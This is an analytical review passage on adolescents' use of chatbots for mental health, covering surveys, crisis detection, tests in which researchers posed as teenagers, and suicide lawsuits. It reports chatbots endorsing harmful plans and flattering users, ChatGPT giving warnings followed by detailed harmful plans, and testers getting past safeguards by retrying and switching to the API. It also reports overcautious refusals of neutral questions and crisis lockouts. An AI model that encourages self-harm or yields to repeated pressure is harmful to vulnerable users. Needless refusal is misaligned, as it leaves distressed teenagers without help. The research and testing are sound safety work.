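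### Why young people choose a chatbot

McBain and colleagues suggest that young people turn to AI because it is cheap, immediate and seems private. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not ask respondents for their reasons. Hao Yu, who worked on both surveys, told the Harvard Gazette that a chatbot also needs no appointment and rarely becomes impatient. Some more direct evidence comes from users. In one study that Høgsdal and colleagues cite, people who had used generative chatbots for their mental health valued the chatbots' availability and found them less judgemental than people. Tulbure's Romanian students gave similar reasons.

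Long waits make immediate answers more attractive. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Mental health and experiences of violence* (2025) found that 53% of teenagers with a diagnosed mental health or neurodevelopmental condition were getting no support, and about half of those were on a waiting list. It also found that the few teenagers who had told nobody about a diagnosed or suspected condition most often said they did not think the problem was serious enough. A chatbot suits someone in that position because they can ask for help without feeling that they are taking a place from somebody worse off.

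A teenager may like a chatbot because her parents and friends won't hear about the conversation, but still worry about what the company does with it. Bodner's team reviewed three surveys, not limited to young people, in which between 37% and 77% of respondents were concerned about privacy or security.

### ChatGPT's answers against professionals' answers

In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, the Norwegian researchers Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026) tested whether young people like the advice itself. They recruited 123 pupils aged 16 to 20 from six high schools. Each participant read two questions from ung.no, a public service where young people write in anonymously and health professionals reply. Each question came with the professional's published answer and one from ChatGPT, and participants did not know which was which.

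Of the participants, 52% recommended ChatGPT's answers, 19% recommended the professionals' answers, and 29% had no overall preference. The clearest reason for preferring ChatGPT was concrete advice they could act on, which 43% praised in its answers and only 5% in the professionals'. Participants also found ChatGPT's answers easier to take in, partly because of the bullet points. Some complained that ChatGPT was too general (11%) or too factual and lacking in warmth (9%). Thirty-one professionals who rated the same material were more critical of both sources and had no clear preference.

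The result provides little evidence about crises, because the researchers left out questions on suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and sexual abuse. An earlier study that Skjuve and colleagues describe found that young people preferred an adult mentor's advice on suicidal thoughts and AI's advice on less sensitive subjects. The participants also judged single replies to other people's problems, so the study did not test what happens when people follow the advice or how ChatGPT responds to follow-up messages.

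The preference also depends on not knowing the source of the answers. In a follow-up experiment reported in *AI aversion?*, Brandtzaeg and Skjuve (2026) randomly assigned 440 Norwegians aged 17 to 21 to see the answers with or without source labels.

| Recommended | Source hidden | Source shown |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers | 39% | 24% |
| Both | 34% | 31% |
| Professionals' answers | 27% | 46% |

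The answers were the same in both conditions, so the labels caused the reversal. When participants knew that a professional had written an answer, 16% praised its concrete advice, compared with 5% when they didn't know. The experiment with labels is closer to real life, since people who open ChatGPT know what they are talking to. But it didn't include the one to five days that professionals at ung.no take to reply, and a teenager who can't sleep may prefer an immediate answer to a better one that comes later.

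### Replacement or addition

Okechukwu and colleagues conclude that pupils use AI in addition to other help. Of the 662 users, 92.1% had also used another source of support that year, and 46.1% had been to formal services, such as health or social care. Only 52 had used AI alone. However, "other support" includes friends, family and websites, and 16.5% of users had only online sources. The question's wording probably also favours this conclusion, because pupils who regard a chatbot as mental health support are likely to be already looking for support elsewhere. A pupil who types his worries into ChatGPT without thinking of it as support would not have ticked the box.

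The American data show the same pattern, but less strongly. Among young people who had talked to a clinician about their mental health in the past six months, 27.7% had used a chatbot for advice, compared with about 17% of the rest. This would be surprising if chatbots were mainly keeping people away from clinicians. But distress could lead the same person to both, and the survey did not measure distress. About 70% of chatbot users had not talked to a clinician in that time, and nobody knows how many of them needed to.

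Surveys that question people only once can't show whether chatbots replace clinical care or encourage people to seek it. Suppose 30 of every 100 chatbot users have seen a clinician. If 30 would have done so without the chatbot, it made no difference. If 45 would have, it replaced care for 15 of them, and if only 20 would have, it may have encouraged 10 to seek help. The survey result is the same in all three cases. Such surveys also don't show whether the chatbot use or the care came first, so they can't distinguish a girl who turned to ChatGPT because her counselling had ended from one who used it between sessions. The two American surveys have the same limits because they did not follow the same people from one survey to the next.

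*Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* surveyed people in the United Kingdom who had lost access to the Ash chatbot when it was withdrawn. Of the 88 who had sought no other support since then, 57% said their well-being over the past month was worse than usual, compared with 42% of all who answered. Losing Ash may have hurt the people who had nothing else, or those who felt worst may have found it hardest to look for something new. Randomised trials could give firmer evidence on whether chatbots discourage people from seeking therapy, but the results of the Kai and Limbic trials conflict.

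### Feeling helped and getting better

None of the surveys measured young people's symptoms before and after they used a chatbot. A "helpful" rating can mean that the advice worked, that the user felt calmer for an hour or that the chatbot was kind. McBain and colleagues warn that it may also reflect flattery. For example, a girl whose friends did not reply to her might well give a high rating to a chatbot that told her she deserved better friends, and then stay at home instead of seeing them.

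A user who gets better may be wrong about why, since depressed teenagers often improve without effective treatment. Someone who confided in ChatGPT during a bad fortnight and felt better by the end could reasonably call it helpful even if it made no difference.

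## Crisis detection and tests with simulated teenagers

User ratings of helpfulness are a poor guide to how a chatbot would respond to someone in danger. Researchers have studied these responses mainly by posing as distressed teenagers. By late 2025, the leading general-purpose chatbots usually responded well when a tester mentioned suicide outright. They were much less reliable when the signs were indirect or emerged over a long conversation, as is often the case with teenagers.

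### From a message to a person

When a teenager tells a clinician about suicidal thoughts, the clinician asks how serious and immediate the danger is, calls emergency services if needed, gives crisis contacts and encourages the teenager to tell a parent or another trusted adult. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, use these practices as background for judging chatbots. The clinician and the teenager may also write a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to call.

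A chatbot has to handle a possible crisis in five steps. It must recognise a possible sign of danger, ask the user about it, reply in a way that keeps them talking, refer them to help such as a crisis line and, if the danger seems real, alert another person. According to Clark's *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), chatbots that act as therapists typically cannot alert anyone and can only express concern and list places to get help.

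During its hospital trial, Woebot for Adolescents compared what users typed with a list of worrying words and phrases. If it found a match, the app reminded users that it was not a crisis service, listed helplines and asked whether they were in crisis. If they answered yes, it alerted a clinician, who phoned the user's parent or carer. Clinicians were on call day and night.

Gleason and colleagues explain what set off the trial's three false alerts. One teenager wanted help for a friend, and another wanted help getting the gift card participants earned by filling in questionnaires. The third had written about "dyed" hair, and the word "dye" set off the alert, presumably because the list allowed for misspellings of "die". The question about being in crisis should have stopped all three alerts, so the teenagers may have misread it or answered yes for some other reason.

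Gleason and colleagues call these "false-negative results" and find the small number reassuring. A false negative is a missed crisis, so they evidently meant false positives, or false alarms. The trial cannot show how many real crises the word list would have caught. Staff learned of both adverse events among the chatbot's users by phoning parents four weeks after the teenagers had lost access to the app.

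### Word lists and classifiers

Clinicians can read every entry in a word list and know exactly what will trigger it, but the list matches words regardless of their meaning. A list that includes "killing" will flag "this maths test is killing me" and will probably miss "I don't see the point of next year".

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, in this case risky or not. It can judge each message separately or read the whole conversation. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested the second approach by giving GPT-5-Chat, a 2025 language model, written definitions of eight problems and having it check complete transcripts for them. Four concerned the user's messages and four the AI therapist's.

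For the test, three clinicians wrote 100 fictional conversations of up to 60 turns and were told to make about half the signs of risk subtle. The classifier flagged every conversation in which human raters saw signs that the user might self-harm, and none of the others. It was less accurate on the AI therapist's replies, missing about a quarter of the conversations in which the therapist responded badly to those signs.

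The detector's sensitivity (the share of real crises it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless conversations it leaves alone) were both 100% for signs of self-harm. However, the confidence intervals suggest that only about 21 conversations contained such signs. The true sensitivity could be as low as 84% and the true specificity as low as 95%. Real teenagers may also drop vaguer hints than clinicians who are writing examples of risk. The system read finished conversations, whereas a chatbot has to decide what to do during the conversation. Szoke and colleagues say that the system is not ready for use with real patients.

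### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations, of which 100 involve a crisis. A detector with 90% sensitivity catches 90 of them and misses 10. If its specificity is 98%, it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 conversations, or 198. Staff therefore get 288 alerts, and only 90 of those (31%) are real.

The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)), where s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and p is the base rate, the share of all conversations that involve a crisis. The base rate makes an enormous difference, even when the detector stays the same:

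| Crises per 10,000 conversations | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 200 | 4% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 180 | 83% |

Szoke and colleagues tested their classifier on a set of conversations in which a fifth contained signs of self-harm, so their results cannot show how many false alarms a school would get. If the classifier's true specificity were 95%, it would raise 495 false alarms in the example with 100 crises. Even if it caught every crisis, only 17% of its alerts would point to a real one.

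Developers can usually make a detector more sensitive by accepting more false alarms. If sensitivity rose from 90% to 97% while specificity fell from 98% to 95%, staff would learn of seven more crises and get 297 more false alarms, or about 42 for each extra crisis. Szoke and colleagues think a slight bias towards false alarms may be right, as it is for smoke detectors, if the organisation has enough people to respond.

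Asking users is an easy way to sort the alerts, but it depends on them answering honestly. If nine in ten of the falsely flagged users say they are fine, the 198 false alarms fall to about 20. But if one in five of the correctly flagged users says the same, the system misses another 18 people in crisis. Seattle's Child, a parenting magazine, reports that researchers testing the consumer version of Wysa could leave its suicide crisis pathway after a single denial, with no follow-up.

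A teenager can die if a chatbot misses a crisis. She may also conclude that telling someone makes no difference, because she hinted at the worst thing on her mind and got a breathing exercise. A false alarm is less serious but still does harm. If a clinician phones her mother about a joke, she may stop writing honestly or delete the app. If she is afraid of someone at home, the call could put her in danger. Zuromski and colleagues note that fear of parents finding out already keeps some suicidal teenagers from seeking help, and that researchers have not worked out how a chatbot could recognise a home where involving a parent is unsafe. Too many false alarms may also make staff slower to act on real ones.

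Users may not act on a referral, even a correct one. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported contacting a crisis line, although the chatbots had suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing. The reviewers found no research on whether teenagers use the contacts they are given. Some companies now let users contact a crisis line from inside the chat, which removes one obstacle, but nobody has published figures on how many young people do so.

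### Researchers posing as teenagers

Clark tested whether ten chatbots would support a troubled teenager's bad ideas. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, four therapy apps, two therapist characters on a role-play platform and two companion chatbots. Clark played three teenagers, each of whom asked the chatbots to support two plans. A depressed 15-year-old girl wanted to stay in her room for a month and talk only to AI friends, and also made a veiled reference to suicide. A 16-year-old boy with signs of mania wanted to leave school and try cocaine. A 14-year-old boy wanted to take a knife to school and to date a 24-year-old teacher.

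The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals (32%), according to the paper's text, although its tables add up to 20. Nine supported staying in the bedroom for a month, four supported leaving school, three supported dating the teacher and one supported taking the knife. None supported the cocaine proposal. All of them responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide, but three endorsed the veiled reference to it, perhaps without understanding it.

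Nearly half of the endorsements were for the bedroom plan, which is the most relevant to CBT because it is the opposite of behavioural activation. Yet chatbots called the plan "mature" and "bold", and some offered to draft a letter defending it to the girl's parents.

According to the paper's tables, the two companion chatbots supported 8 of 12 proposals, the four therapy apps 6 of 24, and ChatGPT and Gemini together 2 of 12. Being sold for therapy did not make an app noticeably safer, though there were too few chatbots for a firm comparison. Clark also made the test hard by praising the chatbots for being supportive and pressing them for a clear answer. Some raised concerns at first but then supported the proposal. A teenager who wants permission might press just as hard. The paper, published in August 2025, names the products but not the model versions, and later versions may behave differently.

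A larger test found a much clearer difference between companion and general-purpose chatbots. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) presented 25 popular chatbots with three emergencies: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault, and drug or alcohol use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. The researchers analysed the data between March and July 2025, and their main text does not give model versions either.

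| Share of conversations | General-purpose (30) | Companion (45) |
|---|---|---|
| Top rating for clinical appropriateness | 83% | 22% |
| Top rating for empathy | 93% | 42% |
| Recognised that the user needed more care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |

The companion chatbots did worse even on empathy, although their makers design them to act as friends. Fewer than half of their makers had a published policy on self-harm, while all ten general-purpose chatbots had one. The study left out chatbots made for mental health, so it cannot be used to judge CBT programs.

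The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025) reports a far worse result for ChatGPT. The campaign group set up accounts for three fictional 13-year-olds, one preoccupied with suicide, one with losing weight, and one with drink and drugs. The group explains in *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* that it wrote 20 messages for each teenager and sent each message 20 times, producing 1,200 replies. It classed 638 of the replies (53%) as harmful, including 44% of those to the suicidal teenager. According to Education Week (2025), 47% of the harmful replies led to a follow-up message that encouraged more of the same behaviour.

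Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. They report in PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs alcohol and suicide* that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised plans for it. A check that looked only for a warning or a helpline number would have passed many of these replies.

The 53% comes from 1,200 replies to just 60 messages, which the group wrote to probe ChatGPT's safeguards, so it is not the chance that a real 13-year-old gets a harmful answer. When ChatGPT refused to answer, the testers tried again. They also sent the repeated messages through OpenAI's interface for software developers, which may not have had the same protections as the app. The test still shows that a determined teenager could get past ChatGPT's safeguards in mid-2025 without any technical skill.

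### Hints spread over many messages

In November 2025, Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, published *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*. The report covers a test of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Meta AI running on Llama 4. Psychiatrists at Stanford helped to design and run the test. Testers used teenage accounts with the available protections, except on Claude, which is for adults only.

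All four chatbots responded significantly better than earlier versions when a tester explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm. They generally gave crisis contacts and encouraged the user to tell an adult. They did much worse in long conversations in which signs of psychosis, mania or an eating disorder appeared gradually. In one, Gemini responded enthusiastically when a tester who had already described symptoms of psychosis said she could see the future. In another, Meta AI recognised a possible eating disorder but dropped the subject as soon as the tester blamed an upset stomach.

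Unlike an explicit statement of suicidal intent, a hint may be alarming only in combination with others. A boy might mention on Monday that he isn't sleeping, on Wednesday that he has given his guitar to a cousin, and on Friday that there is no point in choosing courses for next year. Each remark has an innocent explanation, but a counsellor who heard all three would ask him directly whether he was thinking about suicide.

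Suppose, for example, that 1% of conversations involve a crisis and each of the three remarks is three times as common in those conversations as in others. Any one remark raises the probability of a crisis from 1% to only about 3%, which is too low to justify a phone call to his parents. If the remarks are independent of one another, together they multiply the odds by 27, from 1:99 to 27:99, which raises the probability to 21%. A detector that scores each message separately would never put the probability above about 3%.

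Even with the whole conversation available, a model can overlook a few important words among hundreds of messages about homework. It also tends to follow the user's latest topic and mood, so after a cheerful message it may fail to address an earlier worrying one. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which unsafe content increased as conversations went on, and another in which chatbots responded inappropriately to indirect signs of suicide risk at least 20% of the time.

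The way companies test their models may be part of the reason. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, use short, direct statements, so a company can score well without improving at anything else. By August 2026, when Zuromski and colleagues published their review, the newest models had near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks. The models have made real progress on explicit statements, but with scores this high, those benchmarks can no longer show which models are safer.

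Chatbots can sometimes catch gradual signs. Common Sense Media found that Claude was better than the others at connecting scattered signs and was hard to distract once it had raised a concern. When a tester described one impulsive decision after another, it referred back to the earlier ones and urged her more and more insistently to talk to an adult. But it also made mistakes, and in one conversation it treated a possible sign of an eating disorder as a digestive problem. These results describe the models of late 2025 and may not apply to later ones.

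### When a chatbot refuses to talk

A chatbot can also fail by being too cautious. Zuromski and colleagues describe research in which many chatbots refused to answer even neutral questions, such as what suicide is. A teenager who asks because she is having suicidal thoughts may conclude from a refusal that the subject is too shameful to mention.

In another cited study, only 4% of chatbots' replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention content. Some chatbots gave crisis contacts to people at low risk but missed more obvious cases of high risk.

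Refusal is a particular problem in CBT for depression because hopeless thoughts are some of the thoughts the therapy addresses. If a user writes "nothing is ever going to get better" and the chatbot replies only with a phone number, the user misses the exercise they came for. Szoke and colleagues warn that standard safety filters can cause this. They had to replace the default filter on Microsoft's service before their own classifier could process the transcripts.

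Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Conversational AI and young people's mental health*, argue that detecting distress, refusing to discuss it and referring the user elsewhere may protect developers but can fail to meet a teenager's immediate needs. They also reject open-ended pseudo-therapy with untested chatbots, and want general-purpose chatbots to connect users with evidence-based support. Morris has a professional interest in this approach because he works for Koko, which provides mental health support online. Their argument is still good, because a teenager who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts needs the chatbot to respond to them as well as refer them elsewhere.

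Some apps end the conversation when they detect a crisis. The therapy chatbot Clare directs the user to crisis services and blocks further use of the app, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*. With the detector in the base-rate example, more than two-thirds of the people locked out would not be in crisis. People who were in crisis might learn to hide it to avoid being locked out again.

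Alongside, the chatbot for schools, keeps talking with the user during a crisis. In a simulated crisis, it told the tester what the school counsellor would and would not see, and asked whether she wanted to add a message. This gives a pupil some control when she may fear losing it, and less reason to regret having spoken.

### Purpose-built chatbots in a crisis

Between January and April 2026, Common Sense Media also tested five apps made for mental health. Its report, *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), draws on more than 3,100 exchanges from accounts for children aged 8 to 15. Two of the apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the test or just after, so only Wysa, Alongside and Sonar received ratings.

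Common Sense Media rated the consumer version of Wysa an "unacceptable" risk. When a tester showed several signs of an eating disorder, the app did not start its crisis procedure until she used one explicit term. It also responded cheerfully to signs of mania and psychosis, and lost a safety plan that it had helped a tester write earlier the same day. In Hoodline's *Seattle parents sound alarm as teen therapy bots go off the rails* (2026), Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, describes the consumer app as a self-help tool for adults, but Wysa's terms allow anyone aged 13 or over to use it. Aggarwal also says that the version for schools has different safety controls. Common Sense Media did not test that version.

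Alongside and Sonar did much better because, as in the Therabot trial, safety depended on staff as well as software. When testers simulated a crisis, someone phoned the child's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes. On Sonar, pupils text with trained human coaches, and the software only suggests replies and flags concerns.

Human oversight also has weaknesses. Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a counsellor who relied on the label could have missed the disclosure. A Sonar coach has about 15 active conversations an hour on average, and 30 or more at busy times. Common Sense Media warns that coaches may come to approve the software's suggestions without thinking them through.

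The Common Sense Media institute that ran this assessment gets some of its funding from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates. It says these companies have no influence over its tests or ratings. The ratings are also judgements by its own evaluators, who knew which app they were testing.

Research on generative therapy chatbots has many of the same gaps. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* covers 21 studies published between 2023 and 2025, mostly of CBT programs for adults. Developers focused on shaping the model before release. Twelve fine-tuned it and nine relied on detailed instructions. Few said how accurately their chatbot detected a crisis. Most reported no human monitoring during use, and several had no crisis procedure beyond a general instruction to seek help elsewhere. One chatbot, HopeBot, answered simulated suicidal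 messages with general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care.

Only two of the studies, the trials of Woebot's generative version and of Therabot, formally monitored adverse events. Staff in the Therabot trial had to step in 13 times to correct the chatbot or give safety guidance, for example after it offered inappropriate medical advice. The lack of reported harm in the other studies is not evidence of safety, because they did not formally check for it.

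The reviewers conclude that the most credible systems combine several protections, such as a risk classifier, a clear crisis procedure and human oversight. This is sensible, although no study compared such a system with a simpler one. One team's design takes the language model out of the conversation when software detects talk of suicide or self-harm, and sends a prewritten reply with crisis lines instead. This prevents a badly worded answer, but only when the software recognises the crisis.

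### What simulations cannot show

Tests with simulated teenagers can show that a chatbot can fail, but not how often it fails real users. Zuromski and colleagues found that most studies of chatbots and suicide risk use a single message written by a researcher and a single reply. Even messages written to sound like teenagers reflect adults' ideas of how teenagers write, since none of the studies examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. Adults also decided what counts as a good reply. Young people might find some of the approved replies off-putting, but researchers haven't asked enough of them to know.

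Tests with simulated teenagers also can't show what a real teenager would do after the conversation. Testers can record whether the chatbot gave a phone number, but not whether a teenager would call it, tell a parent or feel too embarrassed to do either. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young chatbot users over time to see whether their suicidal thoughts or use of treatment changed. They worry that a warm, validating reply could make a teenager feel that she has had enough help and delay her from getting more. Chatbots may also help some users at risk of suicide. In a survey of adult students who used a companion chatbot, 3% said it had stopped them from attempting suicide.

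Teenagers' own reports suggest that harmful replies also occur outside tests. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The researchers had only the teenagers' accounts, and some teenagers may have been describing a clumsy reply or a dark role-play. Still, the figure is high enough that testers are unlikely to be finding only very rare cases.

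Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the American crisis service Crisis Text Line, propose following adolescents already at high risk, such as those who have been hospitalized with suicidal thoughts. Several times a day, the teenagers would answer short questions about their mood, any suicidal thoughts and who they had turned to for support. If they also shared their chatbot conversations, researchers could see what the chatbot had written in the hours before suicidal thoughts grew stronger or faded.

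## Deaths, lawsuits and the recording of harm

Tests with simulated teenagers leave open what happens to real ones, and much of the public debate about that question has centred on two deaths in the United States. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a platform for companion chatbots. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Neither product was a purpose-built CBT chatbot. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and no court appears to have decided what part either chatbot played. (Anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.)

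### The Character.AI case

Setzer had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Zuromski and colleagues write that the chatbot discussed suicide with him extensively without encouraging him to talk to his family or a professional. They state this as fact, but the public has seen the conversations mainly in excerpts chosen by lawyers and journalists, so it is hard to know what the rest contained.

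His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her allegation that her son died as a result of long and intimate conversations with the platform's chatbots. A conversation log cannot prove that the conversations caused his death.

Character.AI responded to the growing number of lawsuits partly by changing its product. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025 and introduce age checks. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case, and the court dismissed it. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they also agreed "in principle"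 to settle suits from other families. A jury is therefore unlikely to examine the full logs or hear the companies' defence. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer.

### The ChatGPT case

Zuromski and colleagues write that ChatGPT discouraged Raine from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and offered to write a suicide note for him.

His parents allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

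On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. It disputes responsibility for the death. According to the wiki article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company answered that Raine had experienced suicidal thoughts for years, had consulted other sources, had disguised the purpose of his requests, and had told ChatGPT that his family ignored him when he reached out. OpenAI also says ChatGPT advised him more than 100 times to consult crisis resources.

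The two sides' descriptions of the logs are compatible. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test, ChatGPT often gave a warning and then harmful detail in the same conversation, so a log could easily contain both 100 referrals and the replies that Zuromski and colleagues describe. The number of referrals also supports the family's argument in one respect, because it suggests that the software repeatedly detected signs of danger, and a school counsellor would have phoned somebody long before giving the same pupil a helpline number 100 times.

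Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to whether ChatGPT caused his death, but they are a poor defence of its replies, because crisis safeguards are meant to protect people with such thoughts. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT should have ended the conversation, as his family suggests. Doing so could have left him alone at a dangerous moment, unless someone else learned that he needed help.

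### The litigation in late 2026

Raine's parents filed their case in San Francisco in August 2025. It was the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). In February 2026, a judge combined it with 11 others for joint management as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and Raine's father opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until a new judge took charge.

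The group has grown since then. In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Many of the plaintiffs are adults or the families of adults. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). No trial date appears to be public.

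State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. The main charge in the eight new suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states may have an easier task than the families, because they can argue that OpenAI misled the public and need not prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

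Private plaintiffs filed four more suits on the same day, one over the death of a 15-year-old boy. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT convinced him over three months that he could not live a good life. It adds that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. These are one side's allegations, and the failure to find another cause is not evidence that the chatbot caused his death.

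### What the cases imply for CBT chatbots

A scripted or retrieval-based CBT chatbot could not have produced the replies attributed to ChatGPT unless a person had put them in its library, but it could still have failed to recognise what the boy was telling it. Generative CBT chatbots are more like the products in these cases, and some run on the same kind of model. For example, the gun-violence prevention app BrotherlyACT uses GPT-4, according to Høgsdal and colleagues.

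In their petition to combine the cases, the plaintiffs list the design features that they say made users dependent: long-term memory of personal details, human-like empathy, a tendency to agree, pressure to keep talking and round-the-clock availability. Memory, empathy and availability are also selling points for CBT chatbots. Memory lets a program follow up on last week's exercise, and Shoshani considers availability Kai's main strength. Makers of CBT chatbots would be unwise to remove these three features, but they need to test the features' effects over several months on users who are getting worse. Most trials of these chatbots last two to 12 weeks.

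Of the allegations, the one about detection applies most directly to CBT chatbots. If a chatbot detects a crisis, gives a phone number and continues the conversation, its maker would be open to the same complaint. During the hospital trial of Woebot for Adolescents, a clinician was on call to phone a parent. An app without such staff has nobody to make that call, and it may need them more often than ChatGPT does because it attracts people who are already depressed.

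### Cases in the news

Chatbots have featured in many other reports of psychiatric harm. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched Google News and found 71 articles in English or French, all published between September 2025 and January 2026, that described 36 cases.

| What the articles reported | Articles |
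|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 35 of 61 |
| Psychiatric hospitalisation | 12 of 61 |
| A fatal outcome, in articles about minors | 19 of 21 |
| A fatal outcome, in articles about adults | 17 of 35 |
| ChatGPT as the chatbot | 51 of 71 |
| Character.AI as the chatbot | 10 of 71 |
| Police or medical records as the main evidence | 1 of 61 |
| A possible alternative explanation | 4 of 71 |

The denominators vary because some articles lacked the relevant information. The 61 are articles, although they are called "cases" in the paper's abstract; there were only 36 cases. A death that ten outlets covered therefore counts ten times. The figure of 19 out of 21 shows that journalists writing about a minor and a chatbot in this context nearly always write about a death. It does not mean that nine in ten minors harmed by chatbots die.

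Some selection happens before journalists choose what to cover, because families are more likely to sue over a death than over less serious harm. A lawsuit also gives reporters a story, named parties and chat transcripts. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. The review's search terms, such as "ChatGPT suicide", also favoured these cases and could not have found reports of people whom a chatbot had helped. More than half of the articles gave no information about the person's mental health history.

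Chung and colleagues acknowledge most of these biases and say that media reports cannot establish causes. They still argue that the consistency of the stories points to "a credible risk". The risk is credible, but the consistency is weak evidence for it, because many of the articles describe the same cases and the same law firms filed several of the lawsuits.

None of the chatbots named in the review is a purpose-built therapy product, and only one article described a chatbot in a therapist-like role. This is only slightly reassuring, because far fewer people use therapy chatbots than ChatGPT and the searches did not include the name of any therapy app.

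### Company figures on users at risk

News reports also cannot show how many people were at risk. Companies are better placed to estimate this. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 1.2 million people a week.

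The estimate covers users of all ages, so it does not show how many were adolescents. It is also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged only one harmless user in 1,000, false alarms would account for 0.10 of the 0.15 percentage points. It is just as possible that the estimate is too low, because a count of explicit signs leaves out teenagers who only hint.

Even a perfect count of users in danger would not measure how many users ChatGPT had harmed or helped. No maker of a CBT chatbot appears to have published a comparable figure for its own users.

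### What a case can establish

A single well-documented case can show that a failure is possible. If a log shows a chatbot discouraging a suicidal boy from talking to his parents, the product's safeguards do not always prevent such replies. The reply is a serious fault whether or not it affected what he did next. A complete log also lets investigators find where the replies changed and which safeguard failed.

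An individual case cannot show how often the failure happens. Two deaths among a few thousand users would be alarming, but if there were hundreds of millions of users, we could infer very little from two deaths about the risk to each user. Counting the known cases does not give the rate either, because many harmful conversations never reach a court or a newspaper.

A case also cannot show whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. By late 2025, about one in six American adolescents had asked a chatbot for advice when upset. Even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, about one in six of the adolescents who died by suicide would be expected to have used one this way, and probably more, because distressed teenagers are more likely to turn to chatbots. Some teenagers will therefore die after confiding in a chatbot that had no influence on their death.

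Better statistics would not show whether a chatbot caused a particular death. Suppose researchers found that a chatbot raised its users' risk of suicide by half, a relative risk (RR) of 1.5. The share of users' suicides due to the chatbot would be (RR − 1) / RR = 0.5 / 1.5, or one in three, but the statistics could not show which ones. A chatbot could also prevent more suicides than it caused and still appear in the news only for the deaths, because news outlets seldom report that a suicidal teenager sought help from a parent.

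### Trials that did not look for harm

Randomised trials can supply the comparison that case reports lack, provided researchers look for harm. The five studies of generative apps for young people in Høgsdal's review had between 15 and 657 participants. None used a standard method to assess harm systematically, and none reported adverse effects on mental health. Høgsdal and colleagues warn that this may reflect "a lack of investigation rather than evidence of no harm".

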